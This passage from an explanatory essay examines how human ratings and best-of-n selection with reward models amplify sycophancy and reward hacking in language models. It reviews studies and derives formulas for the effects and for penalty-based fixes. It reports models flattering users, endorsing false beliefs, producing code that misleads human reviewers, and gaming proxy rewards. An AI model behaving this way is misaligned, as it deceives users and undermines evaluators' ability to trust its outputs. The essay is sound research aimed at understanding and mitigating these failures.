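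The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read a single reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to do one or the other.

Endorsement raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes, and by 1.0 for the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions about 13% higher. Many described the endorsing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they don't seem to have thought they were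 being flattered.

Replies that participants believed an AI had written influenced them as much as replies they believed a person had written, even though they rated the supposedly human replies higher.

Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these are ratings rather than choices. They show which reply people would probably choose, but not how often they would choose it. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral reply for comparison, because readers tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. The gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of disapproval as much as a liking for praise. Either preference would have much the same effect on a model trained on ratings.

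### Convincing answers that are wrong

A rater can also choose a wrong answer because it is persuasive, whether or not it agrees with anyone. In a second experiment by Sharma and colleagues, this motive is hard to tell apart from a preference for agreement. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers then chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that convincingly agreed. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a preference model scored highest.

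The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. They were not the user who held the mistaken belief, so they had no obvious reason to want it confirmed. When they chose the agreeing answer, they had probably found it more convincing.

The motives are easier to separate with computer programs, because a program can be wrong without endorsing anybody's opinion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. The researchers started with a seven-billion-parameter coding model trained to imitate correct solutions to programming problems. In a pilot study, people checking such programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The researchers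 therefore trained the model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, as an automatic stand-in for human approval.

Ten students with programming experience then judged solutions to 250 problems without knowing whether each solution came from the model before or after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as truly correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

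The training barely changed how often the programs were correct, but the students approved them 14.3 percentage points more often. Their verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time before the training and 45.7% after it. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the faulty programs before the training and 47.9% after it. Carelessness does not explain the increase, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). The later programs tended to be more tangled and harder to read, so the students relied on their own few tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them.

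This experiment tested the effect of training, not resampling. The students judged single programs from two versions of a model, and nobody generated several programs and kept the best. The result is relevant to selection only because training and selection can both favour whatever the judge fails to notice.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about training than it first appears. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious bugs. They report that about 35% of the programming prompts were cut off before the end. A model that cannot see the whole problem has little chance of learning to solve it, so it may only have been able to learn to look right.

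The critics reran one of two versions of a companion experiment, in which evaluators judged answers to questions about long passages. They did not rerun the programming experiment. With the bugs fixed and a newer model, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate instead of more misleading. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The students' mistakes still show that competent people with ten minutes and a way to run code can miss nearly half of the faulty programs they review. It remains uncertain how often properly conducted training produces such programs.

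### Looking for errors after seeing the answer

In a larger study, Recchia and colleagues, whose experiment with a regenerate button appeared earlier, gave people more time and a search engine, which might be expected to solve the problem. They gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Participants first said how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new probability. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

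GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants with the list were right on 73% and those without it on 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer without researching it. The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and also, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

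Some of the increase could be reasonable, because failing to find an error is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose research turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding nothing is then 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, times as likely if the answer is right, so confidence should rise from 75% to 80%. But if someone finds a contradiction, their confidence should fall from 75% to 33%. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall on the log-odds scale that the researchers used, and the same holds for any other pair of rates. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding nothing wrong.

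Their own explanations fit this reading. One participant, who became more confident in a wrong answer, wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another said they had not come close to an answer and had leaned towards the AI's because it was usually right. The list of points to check helped little. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. There were just twelve such questions, all on specialist subjects, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

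Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a chatbot answered factual questions better than either did alone. Participants who exchanged more messages with the model were right less often, as were those who wiped the conversation and started again, although it had looked as though people were catching the model's mistakes by questioning it. Hard questions probably prompted both longer conversations and more restarts. Participants may mostly have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, which would raise the score without anyone detecting an error.

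### When the judge wrote the prompt

Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators opposed it by 2.3 points. One conjecture is that the bias towards agreement is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena voters do, which would help to explain the gap. For example, a voter who asks for support in a quarrel with a sister has a personal stake in whether an answer takes their side or criticises them, but a stranger judging the same two answers does not.

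Sharma and colleagues made a similar assumption when they designed their misconception experiment. They expected feedback to be more reliable because it came from people other than the user who held the belief. A user who presses "regenerate" always judges answers to their own prompt, so if the conjecture is right, data from paid raters would understate how strongly such users select for agreement.

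The evidence is mixed on whether the attitude in a user's prompt carries over into their vote. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for the more agreeable answer on valid claims was +21.8 when the user seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 when the user invited criticism. On invalid claims, users who invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5). We would expect these results if the attitude carried over. But HH-RLHF shows a similar difference on valid claims (+19.3 against +13.9), even though its crowdworkers were only playing the part of a user.

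The experiments on personal conflicts do not support the idea that having a personal stake makes agreement more appealing. If it did, endorsement should have raised ratings more for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones. Instead, endorsement raised rated quality by 0.46 points for real conflicts and by 0.64 and 0.90 points for the imagined ones. The comparison is rough, since participants discussed their own conflicts in a long conversation but read only one reply about the imagined ones.

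Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. The datasets can't settle it, because they also differ in their topics, instructions, the models that wrote the answers and the kinds of people who took part. A proper test would hold the prompts and answers fixed and change only the judge. Researchers could recruit people who hold a mistaken view and have them write prompts about it in their own words. For each prompt, the researchers would generate two answers of similar length, tone and quality, one agreeing with the view and one correcting it. The person who wrote the prompt would choose between them, and so would strangers who share the view and strangers who don't.

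The comparison needs like-minded strangers because an author differs from a typical stranger both in having written the prompt and in believing the claim. If authors and like-minded strangers both choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and other strangers choose it 50% of the time, then belief explains the difference. In that case, a developer who replaced prompt authors with outside raters would gain little if those raters held the same views. If like-minded strangers instead choose it 50% of the time, authorship explains the difference. Reliably telling 60% from 50% would take roughly 390 independent choices in each group, which is a small study for this field.

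The test should also include claims on which the user is right. Authors know their own situation and what they wanted from the answer, so they may be better than strangers at recognising when agreement is warranted. A developer who replaced them with outside raters could lose that knowledge along with the bias.

Researchers could run a cheaper version by asking strangers to judge the existing Chatbot Arena pairs that contain invalid moral claims, without showing them the original votes. If the margin stayed near +23, it would be due to those prompts and answers. If it fell towards zero, the original margin would be due to the voters, either because they wrote the prompts or because Chatbot Arena users differ from the new judges.

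## A reward model picks the most agreeable of n answers

When raters favour agreement, whatever the reason, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreeing answers higher. Best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring answer, so even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 59% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. Developers commonly train reward models on the assumption that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first answer (the Bradley–Terry model). The reward model therefore learns to score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. If the answers differ in no other way, best-of-n will pick an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the n answers agrees.

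Real answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and tone, and these differences can easily outweigh 0.36. The effect of selection therefore depends on where agreeing answers fall in the whole range of scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived an exact formula for this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

### How selection changes the agreement rate

For a single prompt in which a user states a false belief, A is 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 otherwise. The agreement rate, p, is the average of A over all the answers the model would give, weighted by how often it gives each one.

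The *reward quantile* of an answer, U, is the share of the model's answers to that prompt that score no higher. An answer with U = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the model produces. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so the quantile contains everything about the reward that affects which answer is picked.

The formula also uses covariance, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For best-of-n,

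agreement rate of picked answers − p = n × Cov(A, U^(n−1))

The covariance is taken over the model's unselected answers, before any picking.

The proof assumes that two answers never tie for the highest score. A given answer is picked if each of the other n − 1 draws scores lower. Each does so with probability U, so all of them do with probability U^(n−1). The answer could have come up in any of the n draws, so it is n × U^(n−1) times as likely to be the picked answer as to be the result of a single draw. Averaging A with these weights gives the agreement rate of the picked answers. The weights average 1, so subtracting p leaves n times the covariance.

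Selection amplifies whatever is over-represented among the top-scoring answers, because those answers get most of the weight. With n = 16, the best answer is 16 times as likely to appear as in a single draw, while an answer in the middle of the range is about 1/2,000 as likely. Only answers in roughly the top 17% become more common. With n = 64, only the top 6% do. If agreeing answers make up 30% of the total but 60% of those top few per cent, selection raises the agreement rate, and the scores of the remaining agreeing answers have little effect.

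Since A is either 0 or 1, the formula can also be written as

change = n × p(1 − p) × (average of U^(n−1) among agreeing answers − average of U^(n−1) among the others)

The same reasoning applies if A marks some other property, such as containing a joke or running past 500 words. The reward model also doesn't need to detect agreement to select for it. If it gives higher scores to warm answers, and agreeing answers tend to be warmer, best-of-n will pick more agreeing answers.

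### An exact example

Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a false belief and 70% correct it. The reward model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the correcting answers and between 0.2 and 1.2 for the agreeing answers. This is a moderate preference for agreement, since a random agreeing answer outscores a random correcting one 68% of the time.

The scores fall into three bands. Answers that score above 1 are all agreeing, and they make up 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of all answers. Answers that score below 0.2 are all correcting, and they make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. At every score between 0.2 and 1, 30% of answers are agreeing and 70% are correcting.

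If at least one of the n draws lands in the top band, the picked answer agrees. The probability of this is 1 − 0.94^n. If none does, but at least one draw lands in the middle band, the picked answer agrees 30% of the time. The probability of that case is 0.94^n − 0.14^n. If every draw lands in the bottom band, the picked answer corrects the user. Adding these up gives

P(picked answer agrees) = 1 − 0.7(0.94^n) − 0.3(0.14^n)

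The chance that the selected answer agrees is 30% for a single draw, 45% for n = 4, 74% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 64. The covariance formula gives the same results. For n = 4, U³ averages 0.378 among agreeing answers and 0.195 among correcting ones, so selection raises the chance of agreement by 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.183, or about 15 percentage points.

The model is the same whatever n is, and seven in ten of its answers still correct the user. But someone who sees only the answers picked at n = 64 would conclude that the model almost always endorses the false belief. Selection can create this apparent agreement without anyone intending it.

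In this example the agreeing answers have both the higher average and the higher top scores. If they had only one of these advantages, the direction of the effect might depend on n. Shapira and colleagues give an example of this for training, and a version of it also works for best-of-n. Suppose the 30% of answers that agree all score 1. Of the correcting answers, nine in ten are dull and score 0, and one in ten is excellent and scores 2. The picked answer agrees if the draws include an agreeing answer and no excellent correction, which has probability 0.93^n − 0.63^n.

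| Draws (n) | Agreeing answers score 0.2 higher | A few corrections are excellent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 45% | 59% |
| 16 | 74% | 31% |
| 64 | 99% | 1% |

In the second case, agreeing answers score much higher on average (1 compared with 0.2), so a developer who tested only n = 4 would conclude that selection makes the model sycophantic. At n = 64, selection almost eliminates sycophancy, because 64 draws nearly always include an excellent correction. Selection can also reduce sycophancy at small n and increase it at large n, if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally persuasive.

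### Which answers do real reward models favour?

The formula is a mathematical identity, so it holds for every reward model and can't show which direction is more common. To find out, Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and correcting answers to thousands of prompts, most of them built from factual quiz questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. In others, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether the model is sure.

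For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's stance, and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

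These reward models therefore scored correction higher on most prompts, but agreement higher on a large minority. The researchers then tested whether these average scores predicted the effect of selection. They had a different language model answer the same prompts without the special instructions, and used the reward model to pick the best of n answers. As n grew, the picked answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

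This result is informative because the average scores predicted its direction even though the answers in the first step came from a different model under artificial instructions. Average scores also need not predict what happens at the top of the range, as the second column of the table above shows. The researchers also found that a version of the second model trained further by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version without that training.

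The figure of 30–40% is less reliable. The instruction to support the user probably produced a more encouraging style as well as a different verdict, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the reward models score style. Some prompts also involved no false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour.

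The three reward models were also small and inexpensive to run, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models, including the one that led a public leaderboard at the time, and one older model. They kept only questions on which the reward model gave the right answer the highest score, to exclude those on which deferring to the user might be reasonable. They then added the user's suggestion of a wrong answer to each question. The newer models scored the user's wrong answer above the right one between 24% and 58% of the time (31% for the leaderboard leader), and the older model did so 63% of the time.

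### Why earlier tests pointed in both directions

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues ran an early best-of-n test of sycophancy, using the reward model from the training of Anthropic's Claude 2. They drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and had the reward model pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- *Feedback sycophancy*: the model comments more favourably on an argument when the user says they like it.
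- *Answer sycophancy*: the model's answers to factual questions shift towards what the user suggests.
- *Mimicry sycophancy*: the user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the model repeats the mistake in its analysis.

Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which summarizes these results, reports that feedback sycophancy rose. Training Claude 2 by reinforcement learning increased both feedback and mimicry sycophancy.

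The covariance formula is compatible with all of the best-of-n results, because each behaviour has its own covariance with the reward. A reward model may give high scores to an answer that names the right poet, because raters value accuracy, and also to warm comments on an argument the user likes, because raters value encouragement. Selection then reduces sycophancy about the poet and increases sycophancy in the comments. The contrast between best-of-n and reinforcement learning is also less surprising given that training starts from a different model, uses different prompts, and changes how the model answers prompts it was not trained on.

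Whether best-of-n makes answers more or less sycophantic on average can depend on the starting model. Suppose a reward model favours agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the other 65%, and n is so large that the favoured kind of answer always wins. The picked answers then agree on 35% of prompts. This is an increase in sycophancy if the unselected model agreed 20% of the time on every prompt, but a decrease if it agreed 60% of the time. In both cases, an average over all prompts would hide the fact that the picked answer now always agrees on those 35%.

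A fall in sycophancy therefore doesn't show that the reward model is unbiased. Sharma and colleagues compared the reward model with a modified version of itself, in which they inserted a request for truthful answers before the conversation to be scored. Although the original reduced two kinds of sycophancy, the answers it picked were consistently more sycophantic than those the modified version picked.

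### Selection needs something to pick from

If a model never gives the agreeing answer, even a reward model that strongly favours agreement can't pick it. The factor p(1 − p) in the formula is therefore zero when p = 0. It is also zero when p = 1, because a model that always agrees never produces a correction to select. Shapira and colleagues find the same factor in their formula for training, and conclude that training hardly amplifies sycophancy in a model that answers from its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes.

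For best-of-n, however, a rare answer is very different from one that never occurs. The picked answer can agree only if at least one draw does, so the agreement rate after selection is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in only 1% of its answers. Selection can raise this to at most 15% with 16 draws and at most 47% with 64. A developer who tests the model with one answer per prompt may therefore miss a problem that appears when the released system draws 64.

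In a follow-up to their misconception experiment, Sharma and colleagues again had a model that was told to be sycophantic write 4,096 answers to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one, still picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. So for about a quarter of these misconceptions all 4,096 answers were sycophantic, and for about half, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

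In practice, models often produce answers that agree with the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests by Wang and colleagues in which users stated a wrong answer as their belief. Seven model families agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

An average agreement rate, like an average success rate, can hide differences between questions. If a model always agrees on 64% of questions and never on the rest, best-of-n selection can't change how often users see agreement. But if it agrees 64% of the time on every question, the reward model largely determines whether users see an answer that agrees with them.

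### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If a reward model scores agreeing answers too highly, an obvious remedy is to subtract something from their scores before picking:

corrected reward = R − λ × S

Here R is the original reward, S measures how sycophantic the answer is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example with evenly spread scores, S can be 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for the rest. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the agreeing answers' scores to between 0 and 1, the same range as the corrections. The picked answer then agrees 30% of the time for every n, as it would without selection.

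Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. Let β be the strength with which training favours high rewards, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βR) among the original model's agreeing and other answers. The penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative, since no correction is needed when training would reduce agreement anyway. In the same example the formula gives 0.2 for every β. Among all the trained models that satisfy the condition, the one produced by this penalty stays closest to what training would otherwise have produced. They did not test the penalty in practice, and cite Papadatos and Freedman for evidence that the general approach works.

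Papadatos and Freedman got S from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. They trained it to separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, using about 400 labelled examples. They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward between answers to the same prompt, which kept the original reward as the larger influence.

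In their test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on each poem after the user said they liked it, and again after the user said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each comment was more positive than one written without any hint of the user's opinion. The gap between the two conditions measures how far the feedback follows the user's taste. With the reward model UltraRM and 300 poems, best-of-n widened the gap as n rose towards 32. When the researchers subtracted the penalty, best-of-n narrowed the gap instead.

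With a second reward model, Starling-RM, best-of-n narrowed the gap even without a penalty, and the penalty narrowed it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have lacked the bias because it was trained on preferences generated by AI instead of by people, or because it was too small to learn it. They didn't test either explanation.

These results show that a penalty can reverse the effect of selection, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so elsewhere. The probe was trained partly on comments on other poems in the same format, so the test was close to what it had learned. The test also concerned opinions of poems rather than factual errors, and the researchers left it to later work to determine how the penalty might make answers worse in other ways.

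### What the agreement detector must get right

Penalizing agreement on every prompt raises accuracy when users are wrong but lowers it when they are right. Suppose in the running example that the user's belief is true, that 70% of the model's answers agree with it, and that agreeing answers have the same 0.2 advantage in score. Without a penalty, best-of-16 picks an agreeing, and therefore correct, answer 97% of the time. A penalty of 0.2 lowers this to 70%. When the user's belief is false, the same penalty lowers agreement from 74% to 30%.

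To avoid that loss, the detector has to recognise false beliefs as well as agreement, which is much harder than recognising agreement alone. Papadatos and Freedman found early on that a probe trained only on matters of opinion learned to penalise every kind of agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added examples in which an answer counted as sycophantic only if the user and the model were both wrong.

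Fein and colleagues tried a related method on their five reward models. They looked for a single direction in each model's internal activations that corresponded to agreeing with the user, and removed it. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage. The same method worked well against simpler biases, such as a preference for confident wording. This suggests that the models don't represent unwarranted agreement separately from warranted agreement, at least not in a form that such a simple method can isolate.

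A detector can also miss agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that an answer may endorse a view only by implication or by its choice of facts, and that optimising against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors. Best-of-n exploits these errors without any intent, because an agreeing answer that escapes the penalty keeps its high score.

Suppose in the original example that the detector catches 95% of agreeing answers, and that the penalty puts every one it catches below all the corrections. The other 5% keep their scores of 0.2 to 1.2. They are only 1.5% of the model's answers, but they include everything that still scores above 1. The picked answer agrees with the false belief 4% of the time for n = 4, compared with 30% for a single draw, but the rate rises to 7% for n = 16, 19% for n = 64 and 55% for n = 256. At n = 256, the picked answer is therefore more likely to be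 sycophantic than a single draw, and the detector flags almost none of these sycophantic picks. Real detectors probably do worse than this on subtle endorsements and better on blatant ones, so the answers they miss would also be the hardest for a reader to recognise as sycophantic.

Even a perfect detector leaves the reward model's other biases in place. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalising one feature often pushes selection towards others correlated with it, and they count Papadatos and Freedman's probe among the fixes that carry this risk. They analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. Penalising agreement would therefore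 tend to favour longer answers, and penalising length could favour agreement.

In their clearest demonstration, they trained a small Llama model with a reward that penalised long answers, and the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Sycophancy did not change significantly, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty had neither effect. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so penalising length trains the model to drop its qualifications.

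Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether a fix has removed a bias or moved it to another feature. The same corrected reward model can do either, depending on which language model supplies the answers. They recommend using the corrected reward model in best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two different language models, and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of the resulting answers.

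## More samples, higher scores and worse answers

A reward model can overvalue length, confident wording or the appearance of careful working, as well as agreement. However flawed the model is, the average score of the picked output never falls as n grows, because an extra draw can't lower the highest score. True quality often rises too at first, but it can then fall while the score keeps climbing. Researchers call this *reward over-optimisation*, or reward hacking. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

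### A large reward model stands in for people

Finding the peak takes many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as true quality. The gold model chose the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each proxy then picked the best of n answers from a GPT-3 model, and the gold model scored the picks.

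On average, the proxy scores kept rising with n, while the gold scores rose, peaked and fell. The gold scores followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the outputs and is derived in the next part. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also improved the gold scores.

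Individual prompts vary a good deal around these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten draws. From 100 draws, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

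Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model is flawed too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't account for any gap between the training labels and what people want. The curves show how much accuracy a small reward model loses by imitating a larger one, and a reward model that imitates people could lose more or less.

### How far selection moves the outputs

The previous section showed that best-of-n makes an output with reward quantile U n × U^(n−1) times as likely as it is in a single draw. The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of this ratio over the picked outputs:

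divergence = average of ln(probability after selection / probability in a single draw)

For best-of-n the logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln U. Among picked outputs, ln U averages −1/n, so

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is zero for a single draw, 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Doubling n adds less than 0.7 nats, so even 60,000 draws give only about 10.

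The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is, in general, an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no", each half the time. Selection can at most double the probability of either answer, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers the user draws. For long answers, which rarely repeat word for word, the formula is much closer to the true value.

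Divergence measures how far the outputs have moved but not whether they have improved. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to go past it. The general reason, according to Wahi (2026) in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, is that a large change may lead to outputs that the scorer judges accurately, while a small one may concentrate on outputs near the starting point that the scorer misjudges.

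### When an imperfect score does no harm

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so an error that leaves the order unchanged doesn't affect which output it picks. Wahi gives the example of a reward model that scores every output too high by the same amount.

Random errors do affect which output wins, but they need not cause a decline. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If we measure score and quality from their averages, then

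expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are both 1, the picked output's quality is on average half its score. With 16 draws, the average score is 2.5 and the average quality is 1.25. With 64 draws, these rise to 3.3 and 1.7. The gap between score and quality widens as n grows, but quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that errors of this kind could not explain the falls in quality they saw. They attributed the falls mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on short answers, among which the longer ones were better, may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

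The damage depends on which outputs the reward model misjudges. Two reward models could each misjudge 1% of a language model's outputs and rank the rest correctly. If the first gives its lowest score to some mediocre outputs, the errors do little harm, because best-of-n would seldom have picked those outputs anyway. If the second gives its highest score to some worthless outputs, best-of-n picks a worthless output whenever the draws include one, which happens 4% of the time for n = 4 and 92% for n = 256. A test on randomly chosen outputs could find the same error rate for both models.

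### Four possible curves

The effect of best-of-n on quality follows from the average true quality at each reward quantile u. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy example in which quality is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u). Quality climbs until about the 92nd percentile of the scores, then drops to zero at the very top. Scaling quality so that its maximum is 1 gives these averages:

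| Draws (n) | Divergence (nats) | Average score quantile | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.996 | 0.12 |

A developer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement, even though the output picked from 256 samples is on average worse than a single unselected one.

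Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as n grows, the slope of true quality changes sign at most once, so quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the last pattern "reward grokking" and observed it in a few of their experiments.

They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose quality at quantile u is 3 − u + 2u^20 − 3u^400. It drifts downwards over most of the range, jumps in the top few per cent and collapses in the top fraction of one per cent. The average quality after selection is

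3 − n/(n + 1) + 2n/(n + 20) − 3n/(n + 400)

This falls from 2.59 for a single draw to 2.49 for n = 3, rises to 3.13 for n = 64, then falls to 1.82 for n = 1,000.

The conclusion does hold if quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose quality increases up to some quantile of the score and decreases above it. The effect of raising n is a weighted sum of those increases and decreases, with weight u^n × ln(1/u) at quantile u. A larger n puts relatively more weight on high quantiles, where quality decreases, so once the decreases outweigh the increases, they do so for every larger n. The same argument, with the signs reversed, covers quality that falls and then rises.

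If quality has a single peak, a developer can raise n until measured quality drops and safely stop there. In the counterexample, this procedure would stop at n = 1 and miss the much better results at n = 64.

### Finding the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define the *hacking threshold* as the setting beyond which harder selection lowers true quality, even though the score and the divergence keep rising. In the toy example, the threshold is n = 12 or 13, which give exactly the same quality. Their method for finding it, HedgeTune, requires a sample of outputs that have both a reward model score and a trusted measure of quality, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive judge. It converts the scores to quantiles and solves for the setting where the slope of true quality is zero.

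HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every output has an equal chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At intermediate values, outputs with higher scores are more likely to be picked, but the highest-scoring one is not always chosen.

To measure the benefit, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the scores at the top of the range. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards, measured by the chance that the picked summary beats a random one by at least 10% in true reward. Both methods were compared at the same n, so a developer could have had some of the gain by using ordinary best-of-n with fewer outputs.

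A second experiment used reward models that had learned errors in training, some of them from deliberately mislabelled data. Where quality under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, tuned soft selection matched the peak and stayed near it. In some runs any amount of selection lowered quality, so the best setting was to choose at random.

Soft selection has also had limited success with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models, with 75 candidate actions at a time and separate scores for safety and the task. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best for both safety and the task under every type of scoring error.

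### Distrusting unfamiliar outputs

Other methods use pessimism, giving less credit to a high score when there is reason to doubt it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely. The reward model's average squared error can therefore rise from ε² on ordinary outputs to as much as n × ε² on picked ones. The paper proves that in some cases the loss in true quality grows roughly as ε√n.

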